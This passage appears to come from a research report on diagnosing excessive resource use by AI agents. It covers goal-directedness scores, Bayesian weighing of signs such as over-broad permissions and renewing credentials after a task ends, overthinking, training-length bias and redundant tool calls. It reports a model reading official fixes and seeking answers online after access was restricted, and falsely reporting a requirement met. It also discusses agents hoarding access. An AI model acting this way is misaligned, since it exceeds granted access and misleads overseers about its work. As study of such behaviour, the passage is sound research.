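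Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a more general way to separate what a model can do from what it bothers to do. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the average score from random choices, and *R*\* is the score the model would reach if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means the model did no better than chance. If random choices build towers averaging 14 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model actually averages 16 cm, it scores two thirds.

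To estimate *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Its measuring tool made random errors that averaged out over repeated measurements. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. Then they simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size during the full task. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most did worse on the full task than in the simulation. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling one model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

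These models used too little of a resource, but agents can also use too much. The score cannot detect excess because it is based on the height of the tower, not the number of measurements. A model that measured every block a hundred times could score close to 1.

Everitt and colleagues also tried the number of measurements as a measure of goal-directedness, reasoning that a motivated model will keep going even as each new measurement adds less. They acknowledge that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, in which case the count can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behavior. This ambiguity is a serious problem for studying waste, because a careful model and a stuck one could both take the same fifty measurements. Only changing the value of measuring would show whether the model was being careful or was stuck.

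The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. An agent that accumulates for its own purpose could score high or low, depending on whether that purpose interferes with its assigned work. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds tasks with several goals and rearranges a grid in ways that keep the task equally difficult. Rearranging the grid is like removing a cue, because it changes how the problem looks but not the value of solving it. The paper also examines the agent's internal activity for information about the goal.

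### Further signs of accumulation

Investigators can't always rerun an agent with a resource made worthless, so they may have to look for other signs in its behavior.

An agent with a drive to accumulate should prefer resources it can keep to ones it can use only once. If it can answer a question with either a single calendar lookup or a lasting credential, it has a reason to choose the credential. But a careful agent with no interest in later tasks may also choose the credential, in case the lookup fails and it has to try again. An agent may also choose the credential only because it is listed first. The choice is better evidence of a drive to accumulate if the lookup is certain to work and the experimenter varies the order of the options.

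It is easy to check whether an agent gives resources back, but the result is easy to misread. Training that rewards only outcomes gives an agent no reason to close an account or revoke a credential after it has answered, so most agents may not do so unless told to. Returning a credential isn't conclusive either, since the agent could have copied the data it wanted first. A more informative test is whether an agent keeps something that it has been clearly asked to return and is able to return.

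An agent blocked from a resource may look for another route to it. This is evidence against simple habit, because a habit is a fixed response to a cue and finding a new route takes planning. But it does little to distinguish a drive to accumulate from determination to finish the task. Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower that fell partway through, and took rebuilding as a sign of commitment to the assigned goal. Looking for another route suggests accumulation only if the task no longer needs the resource.

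Effort to keep a resource is the strongest of these signs. An agent that renews a credential after its task has ended, using tokens it needs elsewhere, is spending them on something that can only help later. But the agent may not know that its task has ended. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, would keep its equipment so that it could go on checking its 32 paperclips. The agent may also be following an instruction never to lose access, or the harness may renew credentials automatically, in which case the agent made no effort.

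### How far the signs should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation after a new observation, based on how probable the explanation was beforehand and how much more often the observation occurs when the explanation is true than when it is false. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's runs involve accumulation, and that in 90% of those runs the agent requests a broader permission than its task needs. Suppose it also does so in 40% of all other runs, because broad requests are often the simplest way to get a job done.

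Out of 10,000 runs, 100 involve accumulation, and 90 of these include an over-broad request. Of the other 9,900 runs, 3,960 also include one. So 4,050 runs include an over-broad request, and 90 of them involve accumulation. Seeing such a request raises the probability of accumulation from 1% to just 2.2%, even though 90% of the runs that involve accumulation include one.

Now suppose the agent also pays to renew the credential after its task has ended, and that this happens in 70% of runs with accumulation and 5% of the others. That leaves 63 of the 90 accumulating runs and 198 of the 3,960 others, so the probability of accumulation rises to 63/261, or about 24%. Renewal is less common than the request among accumulating agents, but it is much stronger evidence because so few other agents do it. If the agent asks for too much and then lets the credential lapse, the probability drops to about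 0.7%, which is lower than before the investigator saw anything.

The result depends heavily on the 1% starting point, which nobody has measured. The same two signs would raise a starting point of 0.1% to 3%, and one of 10% to 78%. Investigators who agree on what the log shows could therefore reach different conclusions about the agent if they chose different starting points.

The calculation also assumes that, among runs without accumulation, an over-broad request makes renewal no more likely. That assumption would fail if the two had a common cause, such as an administrator's template that requests every permission and renews them all. If 35% of the runs without accumulation that made an over-broad request also renewed the credential, the two signs together would raise the probability of accumulation to only 4.3%. An investigator who counts several effects of one default setting as separate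 evidence will overestimate that probability.

### Several ways to pass a devaluation test

Schulz and Scheuber caution that devaluation tasks are simple enough to be solved in many ways, so one can infer little from behavior alone about what produced it. An agent might stop searching because it has understood that the result no longer affects the answer, or because the prompt contains the word "worthless" next to the name of the search tool. Changing the wording helps tell these explanations apart, and so does devaluing the result indirectly. For example, if the client mentions that she works on public holidays, the agent has to infer that the Lisbon search is pointless.

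Another proposed test looks inside the agent. If a strong habit is the problem, the agent should still accurately represent what each action produces, and silencing the pathway from cue to action should make it sensitive to the outcome's value again. If weak goal-directed control is the problem, the agent should represent what its actions produce less accurately, and silencing the pathway should not restore that sensitivity. The test requires the habitual and goal-directed components to be separable, which Schulz and Scheuber say is rare in current models.

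The table is also incomplete, because it covers only accumulation as a means to something later. An agent could instead come to value a resource for itself, as the key collector described earlier came to value keys. It would keep collecting keys even if they were useless for everything, so it would seem to be acting from habit. But unlike an agent acting from habit, it would still collect keys when the familiar cue was gone, and would probably collect fewer if it had to give up something else it valued for each one.

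### Agents that guess what the experimenter wants

Language models learn from text that includes psychology papers and stories about machines that seize power. An agent that reads "this credential will be useful for later tasks" may keep the credential because that is how such a story usually continues. Similarly, people who work out what a psychology experiment is about may produce the expected result. Psychologists call the hints they respond to demand characteristics.

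Schulz and Scheuber propose that, before running an experiment, researchers show the prompt to models from other developers and ask them to predict the outcome. If the models predict its direction and rough size, the experiment can't distinguish a real change in the agent from a continuation of familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious after reading accounts of trauma and less anxious after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted both changes from the texts alone.

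A change produced by training needs a different control, called a told copy. This is the agent as it was before training, with the trained agent's training history described in the prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, the description alone may be enough to produce the behavior.

The checks matter more for explaining an agent's behavior than for judging whether it did harm. An agent that keeps a credential because the prompt reads like the start of a heist story has still kept it. But the same agent may return the credential when the prompt reads like office work, so the test result would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A test can avoid this problem by letting the agent find out that a resource is useless by using it, with no description in the prompt for the agent to complete.

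### Acquisition as a habit

Training could turn acquisition itself into a habit. This is an inference from the definition of habit, not an experimental finding. Suppose an agent trains on thousands of office tasks that are easier with broad access. If reward depends only on the outcome, training would reinforce requesting full access whenever a permission form appears. Eventually the form alone might trigger the request, even when the agent has no use for the access now or later.

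By the tests in the table, this agent would not be accumulating. It would keep asking for credentials that expire immediately, and it would stop asking if the form disappeared. An investigator would also find no plan to accumulate access in its reasoning. Yet the agent could end up with access to thousands of mailboxes, and anyone who broke into the system would get that access too. A mistaken command would also affect many more mailboxes than it should.

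A habit of requesting unneeded access would be easier to contain than a plan to accumulate it. The agent probably wouldn't look for another route if its request were blocked, or resist if its credentials were revoked. But telling the agent that it doesn't need the access might achieve little, because the habit doesn't depend on how useful the access is. The developer would have to penalize needless requests in training, or the administrator would have to refuse them. Until then, any credentials the agent held would also be available to other agents on the same system that had a use for them.

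## Excessive reasoning tokens

The calendar agent generated 20,000 reasoning tokens to answer a simple question, and the bill doesn't show how many it needed. Researchers use "overthinking" for reasoning that continues after it stops improving the answer. They can measure it by cutting a model's reasoning short and checking whether the model already gets the answer right.

### Cutting the reasoning short

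Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Six models reasoned about every question 16 times each. The researchers divided each stretch of reasoning into steps of roughly 256 tokens. They kept everything up to the end of a given step, had the model answer from there 16 times, and recorded the share of right answers. Repeating this at every step gave a curve of accuracy against tokens, from which they calculated two figures:

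overthinking ratio = 1 − *L*(*k*\*)/*L*(*n*)

accuracy loss = *P*(*k*\*) − *P*(*n*)

Here *L*(*k*) is the number of tokens up to step *k*, *P*(*k*) is the share of right answers from that point, and *n* is the last step. The peak, *k*\*, is the earliest step with the highest *P*(*k*). Suppose a model reasons for 8,000 tokens, first reaches its best score, 15 right answers out of 16, after 2,000 tokens, and scores 14 out of 16 at the end. Its overthinking ratio is 75%, and its accuracy loss is about 6 percentage points.

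On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy peaked, ranging from 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points between the peak and the end. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a smaller share, 61.4%, came after the peak, but accuracy fell by 17.0 points. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may stop sooner.

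Some of the loss on the science questions is probably luck, because the peak is the best of many noisy scores. If a model had an even chance of being right at each of 32 stopping points, and answered 16 times at each, its best score would average about 75%. That would look like a loss of 25 points even though its accuracy never changed. Models usually score close to the maximum on MATH500, so luck can't raise the peak as much there, and the 78.8% is more reliable.

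Finding the peak also requires the correct answer, which the model doesn't have. The model spends some of the tokens after the peak on checking, which can be worthwhile when it can't tell that it is already right. Excess depends on what the agent could know when it acted, so not all of the 64.3% is excess.

Guan and colleagues also calculated how few tokens could match the accuracy of full reasoning if the stopping points were chosen perfectly. Matching it would take 14.2% of the tokens with a separate stopping point for each attempt, and 35.0% with one cap for all attempts at a question. But nobody knows the best cap for a question in advance, and the practical methods they tested fell short of these limits.

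Continuing to reason can also do harm. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish overthinking that only wastes tokens from overthinking that loses a correct answer in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They worked mainly with models that reason about images as well as text. Stopping each model at the first point where it could give the right answer raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average. This method counts lucky guesses as correct answers, so it exaggerates the gain. But the models lost correct answers on 24% of open-ended questions and only 11% of multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier, so luck can't be the whole explanation. Losing a correct answer doesn't help an agent do its task or accumulate anything.

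The content of the extra tokens also suggests confusion. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 960 attempts by a small model at problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. Among attempts of similar length, the wrong ones contained more repeated calculations and more self-contradiction.

### How training code can lengthen answers

Part of the excess may come from the arithmetic of training. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model answers each question several times. The algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for the group:

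advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. A penalty of 1 therefore comes to 0.01 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 for one of 1,000. Training discourages each token of the long answer a tenth as strongly, so over many updates the model's wrong answers can grow longer. Nobody has rewarded length, and the model gets nothing from it. Among right answers, the division favors short ones, because they receive more reward per token.

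To test this, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with GRPO and again with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by length. Answers grew longer under both algorithms as scores improved. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited their length, and its wrong answers on test problems were much shorter. Dr. GRPO also omits the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

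The same division by length appears in five open-source implementations of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, whose mathematical definition doesn't include it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because each block of text has the same length.

Other researchers doubt that the division does much to lengthen answers overall. *Cliff* (2026) concludes that GRPO lengthens answers only when the right ones are already longer than the wrong ones. Every complete answer has one token that ends it, and the rest continue it. Suppose a right answer has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one has 100. The reward for the right answer adds 0.999 to continuing and 0.001 to stopping, while the penalty for the wrong one subtracts 0.99 from continuing and 0.01 from stopping. The net effect is +0.009 for continuing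 and −0.009 for stopping. If the right answer is the shorter one, the signs reverse and training favors stopping.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because rewards and penalties roughly balance. In a related algorithm, GSPO, correct answers dominate the updates, and the model's answers tend to get shorter.

These findings are compatible, because a model's answers could get shorter on average while its wrong answers stayed long. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in a small model trained with GRPO, although this could be because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors. Either way, two developers could reward the same answers and get models that reason at different lengths because their code averages the results differently.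 A long chain of reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model values computation.

### Spillover from hard questions to easy ones

The division by length has no direct effect on questions that the model always answers correctly. If every answer in a group scores 1, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, followed a set of such questions through training and found that the answers grew longer anyway. Answers to easy questions that the model had not trained on also grew longer.

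Wu and colleagues think the extra length on easy questions comes from training on hard ones. Words such as "wait" and "however" often begin a new round of checking, which can help with a hard problem. Training on hard problems makes those words more likely in general, since the model uses the same parameters for every question. On an easy question, they can then lead to unnecessary checking. During training, the use of these words and the length of answers increased together on both easy and hard questions, and more on the hard ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because something else could have caused both increases.

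The remedy targets only questions the model already answers reliably. When every answer in a group is right, the training program cuts off any answer whose length is more than three standard deviations above the group's average. An answer that loses its conclusion this way no longer earns the reward, so training discourages it. The cuts affected only about 0.5% of answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 78% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%.

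The cuts explain only part of the result, because the model also received more training in mathematics, under a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer that would discourage length by itself. Under the same limit, a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72.4% to 65.3% accuracy. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it scored 73.2% and still used 60% fewer tokens than before.

Spillover looks like habit, since the model repeats something that worked before where it has no use. But the model may also be misjudging how hard the question is. An experimenter could tell these apart by putting a verified answer in the prompt. If the model had only misjudged the difficulty, it should then stop checking, so continued checking would suggest habit.

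### Effort settings

Some developers now penalize length in training. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K3's training penalizes attempts that exceed a token budget for the problem, and the training of Inkling, another open model, penalizes each token. Both models, like many others, let the user set the effort level.

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at a range of effort settings and picked out the tasks that each model solved at every setting. More effort could not improve the success rate on these tasks, but it usually raised the cost, in one case to 42 times the cost at the lowest setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 model calls and $0.27 per task at low effort, and 28.4 calls and $1.24 at extra-high effort. Nearly half of the added cost came from input charges for the growing history.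 The study covered only 44 software problems and ran each one once per setting, so the exact figures are rough, but costs rose in the same way across models and benchmarks.

The user chose the effort setting in these runs, so the model is not solely responsible for the excess. An investigator should check that setting before looking for a motive in the model. The user may not have known the setting was higher than necessary, though, since a successful run doesn't show whether one with less reasoning would also have succeeded.

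The effort setting doesn't explain all of the excess, because a model set to high effort could still work hard only where the task calls for it. Sun and colleagues found that the setting instead acts like a fixed multiplier on computation. When models chose their own effort level from the task description, they did not consistently beat random allocation. This suggests that models also use too many tokens because they misjudge how much effort a task needs.

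Much of the extra effort went into checking. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 verification steps at low effort and 12.3 at its highest setting, counting only tasks it passed at both. Extra checks don't always catch errors. In one task that GPT-5.6-sol had passed at low effort, the model reported at its highest setting that its output met a numerical requirement, but the external test showed that it didn't.

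Higher effort also made GPT-5.6-sol more likely to look for a ready-made answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment included each project's history, which can contain the official fix. The model read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high, so it may have made some of the additional calls to find it. After the history was removed and internet access was restricted, the model still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks at extra-high effort, compared with 9.1% at low effort. Looking for another route to a blocked resource can be a sign of accumulation, but these answers had no obvious use beyond the current task. The searches are better explained as task-bound acquisition, and the user's effort setting made them more frequent.

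Turning reasoning off can cost more than setting it to low. On the tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 with low reasoning, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. The charges for rereading its history over the extra calls outweighed the savings on reasoning tokens. A developer who penalized only reasoning tokens could increase an agent's total resource use.

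Users can avoid some of the excess by starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a reliable check shows that the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest setting. Some of the improvement may come from getting two attempts at difficult tasks.

### What stuck agents ask for

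How an agent chooses between resources can show more about its skill than how many tokens it uses. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, studied these choices in coding agents that had failed at a task. They collected 194 faulty functions written by a small model, Qwen3-4B, and 126 failed repairs to real software projects by an agent running the larger Qwen3-14B. They froze each failure and gave a model one chance to fix it.

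Before the model revised the code, the researchers could supply any combination of three resources. Computation allowed the model to write up to 2,048 tokens of diagnosis and planning. Information was a specification of what the correct code had to do, written by another model that had access to the reference solution. Feedback was a report from running the faulty code on a set of tests. The researchers then scored the revised code on other tests the model had not seen.

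Three resources make eight possible combinations, and the researchers tried them all on each failure. They calculated the value of a resource by averaging the improvement it brought across the four combinations of the other two. For GPT-5.6 on the faulty functions, where the score is the share of unseen tests passed, the value of the specification works out as follows:

| Other resources supplied | Score without specification | Score with specification | Improvement |
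|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.813 | 0.903 | 0.090 |
| Feedback | 0.846 | 0.910 | 0.064 |
| Planning | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.057 |
| Feedback and planning | 0.865 | 0.909 | 0.044 |

The average improvement is 0.064. Across the six models tested on the functions, the specification produced an improvement of 0.064 to 0.136, compared with 0.007 to 0.033 for feedback. Two of the models also received irrelevant text of the same length as the specification, which made no measurable difference.

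The gain from planning was 0.131 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.007 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it leveled off quickly as plans got longer. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 40 hardest functions, a 256-token plan brought 61% of the improvement of a 2,048-token plan, and doubling the limit to 4,096 tokens added nothing.

The specification was worth between 0.048 and 0.103 to the four models tested on the software projects. Feedback had no measurable value, and code retrieved from the project, which a working agent could get, did not help either. The specification's full benefit came from knowing both where the fix belonged and what it had to do. Knowing only what the fix had to do brought between 17% and 57% of that benefit, while knowing only where it belonged brought none.

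The researchers then let each of the four models choose between a planning pass, a specification, a test report and nothing. Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for the test report 95% to 100% of the time. On the functions, their choices brought only 10% to 27% of the improvement available from picking the best resource for each failure. They would have done significantly better by choosing at random, and better still by always asking for the specification. The specification also brought more improvement per token on the functions, so the fact that test reports used few tokens doesn't justify the choice.

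GPT-5.6 asked for the specification on 49% of the functions and did slightly better than random choice, though the difference was not statistically significant. On the software projects, it asked for feedback 71% of the time. All four models would have done better on the projects if they had always asked for the specification, and the difference was significant for three of them.

A skilled maximizer would pick the resource that most improved its result. Three of these models almost always picked one that helped them little, which is evidence that they aren't skilled maximizers. This also makes it less likely that they could carry out an effective plan to accumulate resources, which requires knowing which resources are useful.

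However, an agent can aim for the best outcome and be wrong about how to get it. The models could not know how good the specification would be, and an agent in real use could not normally get a specification based on the reference solution. Running tests is sensible in ordinary coding, where an agent also uses the results to judge when it can stop. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this benefit, because each model revised the code only once.

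A single choice also can't show how an agent responds when circumstances change. If the models asked for feedback out of habit, they would still ask after learning that the report would repeat what was already in the prompt. If they had misjudged the feedback's value, they should switch to the specification after seeing what each resource did for them over several attempts. Lyu and colleagues did change the order of the options, and the three models still chose feedback at least 63% of the time. GPT-5.6 was less consistent, requesting the specification 5% to 49% of the time depending on the order and the type of task, so its apparently better judgment may partly reflect where the option appeared in the list.

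The experiment also could not have revealed a drive to accumulate resources, because it offered the models nothing worth keeping. A test report on faulty code has little use once the code works, and a specification for one function is unlikely to help with the next task.

### What the length of reasoning can show

A model uses up reasoning tokens as it generates them, so it can't hoard them by reasoning for longer. An agent that plans to keep a credential and one that doesn't could each use 20,000 tokens on the Lisbon question. If both kinds of agent are equally likely to reason at length, long reasoning should not change an investigator's estimate of the chance of accumulation. If unused tokens carry over to later tasks, long reasoning about an easy question should lower that estimate.

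Reasoning can still help an agent accumulate if it leads to something that lasts, such as a renewed credential. The evidence of accumulation would then be the credential or the content of the reasoning, because an agent that repeatedly checked the holiday calendar could use just as many tokens.

In the Lisbon run, an investigator could measure the excess by cutting the reasoning short. If the agent could already answer correctly after 2,000 tokens, it didn't need the other 90% of its reasoning to reach the answer. The investigator could also rerun the task at low effort. If the agent still answered correctly using only 3,000 tokens, the effort setting would account for most of the tokens used in the original run. Neither test would show why the agent had access to the whole company's workspace, or whether it would try to keep that access.

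## Redundant tool calls

The Lisbon agent ran the same search three times, and it's clear from the log that the last two searches added nothing. Most needless calls are harder to spot because each one looks like a reasonable step. Researchers therefore often start by testing what a model can do without tools. If it can already answer a question reliably, it probably doesn't need a tool for it.

### Calls on questions a model can already answer

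Zeng and colleagues gave 16 models the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Each model first tried every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as easy for a model if it got the answer right at least half of the time, and as hard otherwise. The researchers then let each model choose whether to write code and run it in a Python interpreter.

The models averaged 0.93 tool calls per easy problem and only slightly more, 1.03, per hard problem. Both figures are means of three group averages. On easy problems, the group averages were 0.53 for six frontier models, 0.86 for six general-purpose open models, and 1.42 for four models trained to use tools through reinforcement learning. Individual models ranged from 0.09 calls per easy problem for GLM-4.6 to 3.09 for ReTool-32B.

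The models were more selective about calling tools on competition mathematics. On AIME problems, the frontier models averaged 1.22 calls when they could solve the problem alone and 1.81 when they couldn't. The division of problems into easy and hard is doubtful for at least one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more often than it succeeded on 959 of the school problems, compared with 227 for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. A fault in how the test collected or graded Claude's answers seems more likely than a real gap in ability.

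The frontier models scored an average of 6.8 percentage points lower on the easy school problems when they had the interpreter. Some of this drop is a selection effect, since a few problems counted as easy only because the model got lucky on its first eight attempts. But luck can't explain much of GPT-5.2's fall from 99.3% to 95.0%.

Overuse varies widely between models. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks in fields such as finance and medicine, including control tasks where tools were available but unnecessary. Most models answered the control tasks directly. The Llama-3.1 models tended to call a tool every time, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 89 percentage points lower on these tasks than a Qwen model of similar size. Size therefore can't explain the difference, and training is the most likely cause.

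Longer tasks leave more room for waste. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of research tasks for general assistants. It found that in 82.8% of the runs, the agent could have left out at least one tool call, or merged it with a neighboring call, without breaking the chain of evidence for its answer. Such calls made up 68.0% of all calls. The larger model did only slightly better than the smaller one.

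The most common removable calls were those that returned nothing new, such as aimless searches or another check of a confirmed result. These did the least harm. Repeated calls were more often associated with wrong answers, partly because an agent stuck in a loop can run out of calls before it answers. Agents also found useful clues but searched elsewhere instead of following them up.

The 68.0% figure probably overstates the excess, because Ye and colleagues labeled the calls with hindsight. Some excess calls are also welcome. In *OverAct* (2026), annotators reviewed 100 runs in which an agent had made calls beyond the smallest set needed to meet the request. Putting themselves in the user's place, they judged 71.2% of the excess calls unwanted, 17.0% neutral, and 11.8% wanted.

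### Misjudged knowledge and outcome-only reward

Zeng and colleagues trace tool overuse to two causes, one of which is that models misjudge their own knowledge. To measure what a model knew, they had it answer each question 1,024 times without tools, then compared its success rate with the number of calls it made when it had the interpreter. A model that judged its ability well would make more calls on the questions it usually got wrong without tools. Qwen3-8B instead averaged 2.2 calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, and often made none on questions it got right less than 20% of the time.

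To correct this, Zeng and colleagues collected pairs of answers to the same question, one with at most a call or so and one with many, and trained the models to prefer the first. Calls fell by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in ReTool-32B, and accuracy rose slightly in both. The researchers take these results as support for their diagnosis, but training on pairs that differ in the number of calls would have reduced calls whatever had caused them.

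The other cause is outcome-only reward. During reinforcement learning with this kind of reward, Qwen2.5-7B's tool calls per AIME problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Its accuracy also rose, so some of the added calls may have been useful.

Zeng and colleagues continued the training with a different reward to find out how many calls the model could do without. A right answer still scored 1 and a wrong answer −1, but each call now took 0.05 off the score of a right answer. If a model is almost certain to be right, its first call is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by about 2.5 percentage points. If its chance is only 20%, an increase of about half a percentage point is enough, because the penalty applies only to right answers. The penalty therefore discourages calls mainly on easy questions.

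Averaged over GSM8K and two years of AIME problems, tool calls fell by 66.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Accuracy fell by about one point in the smaller model and rose by less than a point in the larger. The smaller model learned to make most of its calls on harder questions. It went from 2.2 calls per problem to 0.3 on GSM8K's school problems, with no loss of accuracy, and from 8.6 to 2.5 on the 2025 AIME problems.

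Ordinary training may also give a model little chance to discover that it can manage alone. *Learning When Not to Act* reports that common training methods produce very few attempts without a tool call, so there is little to compare the tool-using attempts with. The proposed remedy forbids tools in at least two of every 16 attempts at a question. It also multiplies the reward for each attempt by

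*d* + (1 − *d*) × *e*^(−*k*)

where *d* is the share of attempts that failed and *k* is the number of calls beyond the fewest in any successful attempt. Suppose an attempt succeeds with two extra calls. If 12 of the 16 attempts succeeded, it keeps 35% of its reward. If only two succeeded, it keeps 89%, because extra calls on a question that hard may be worth exploring.

Compared with ordinary GRPO training, this cut calls by 18% to 25% in three small models and raised their average scores by 7% to 10%. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the whole reduction came from questions that required searching. On mathematics, the model still called tools by default, about as often as before. It made roughly one call for every GSM8K problem, even though the original model could solve 90.2% of those problems with no tools.

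Developers can also cut too many tool calls. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional reward for efficiency, and it drifted toward making no calls. Their own method sets an expected number of calls for each task before training, and gives little credit for saving a call if the agent then misses evidence it needed. Users can put a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt to choose how freely the agent calls tools. Three models were tested on GAIA at two effort levels. In all six cases they made fewer calls than before training, and success rates rose in five cases and held steady in the sixth.

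### What easy removal says about motive

If training can remove two thirds of a model's tool calls without much loss of accuracy, those calls contributed little to the task. Most of them were probably waste rather than an attempt to accumulate resources, since using a Python interpreter to do a sum gives the model almost nothing it could keep for later.

The ease of removing redundant calls through training is poor evidence for any particular cause. Training can remove a habit, correct a misjudgment or penalize calls that previously carried no penalty, and all three would reduce the number of calls. It can also suppress useful calls, as the collapse in Ye and colleagues' comparison model shows.

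The models called the interpreter less under the new reward, which is weak evidence against a strong attachment to the calls themselves. A model that valued the calls for some other purpose would have had to give up reward to keep making them. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) provides similar evidence from an agent that works with images. An addition to its training reduced redundant calls from 13.5% of the total to 1.0%, but choosing the wrong tool remained its most common fault, so redundant calls seem to have been easier to train away than poor tool choice.

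None of this shows how the models would treat a resource that lasts. An agent could readily give up pointless calculations and still hold on to a credential. An experimenter can learn more about motive by changing the model's circumstances rather than the model itself.

### Searching for what the instructions already contain

*LLM within MCP Matters* (Cho, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes LexLink, a working server that gives models access to Korean law. To fetch a law, a model normally has to search for its identification number and then request the text. LexLink's instructions include a table of the numbers for the 20 most popular laws, such as 001706 for the Civil Act, so the model can skip the search for those laws.

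The researchers asked 24 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for the first article of each of five listed laws. They asked each question 50 times in each of nine versions of the setup, for a total of 54,000 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model's first call requested the right law by its number.

Nearly all the models could use the table, but many didn't when they also had a search tool. Without the search tool, 23 of the 24 models used the table correctly in at least 98% of trials. With it, nine of them fell below 15%, including GPT-5 at 1% and Gemini 3 Pro at 2%. The older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 99% and 100%.

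Cho and colleagues tried three ways to change this: an order, marked as critical, to use the listed numbers and not search for those laws; a worked example of the right and wrong calls; and a warning in the search tool's description. GPT-5.2 used the table in 5% of trials at first, never with the order, and every time with the example, even when the order was there too. The smaller GPT-5 mini rose from 0% to 66% with the order but stayed at 0% with the example.

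When a model's instructions already contain the number, searching for it is worthless, so this is close to a devaluation test, which checks whether a behavior continues after its outcome loses value. If the model searches anyway, that is consistent with habit. Cho and colleagues speculate that training rewarded successful tool calls and so taught models to use a matching tool whenever there is one.

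They also allow that a model may have "a rational taste for verifiable tool output". A table in a set of instructions could be out of date, while a search returns the current record, and the model loses nothing by searching. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved as if it had this kind of reason to search. It used the table every time for the three easier questions, but only 16% and 0% of the time for the two hardest, where it was less obvious which entry matched. If the mere presence of a search tool had triggered the searches, how often the model searched should not have depended on the question.

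GPT-5.2's behavior is harder to explain this way, because the example didn't make the table more reliable. It may have made the table *seem* more reliable, or given the model a pattern to copy. An experimenter could test whether the model searches to check the table or out of habit by telling it that the search tool reads from the same table. Searching would then verify nothing, so a model that was only being careful should stop searching.

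The study covers one server and only the first call of each run. Removing the tool also leaves a model with fewer options, so success without the tool shows that the model can read the table, but not that it noticed the table when both were available.

A tool can affect a model even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models simple factual questions, with and without a tool that covered the same subject but could not help. For example, they asked for the capital of Australia and provided a tool that looked up current data about places. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5% with one.

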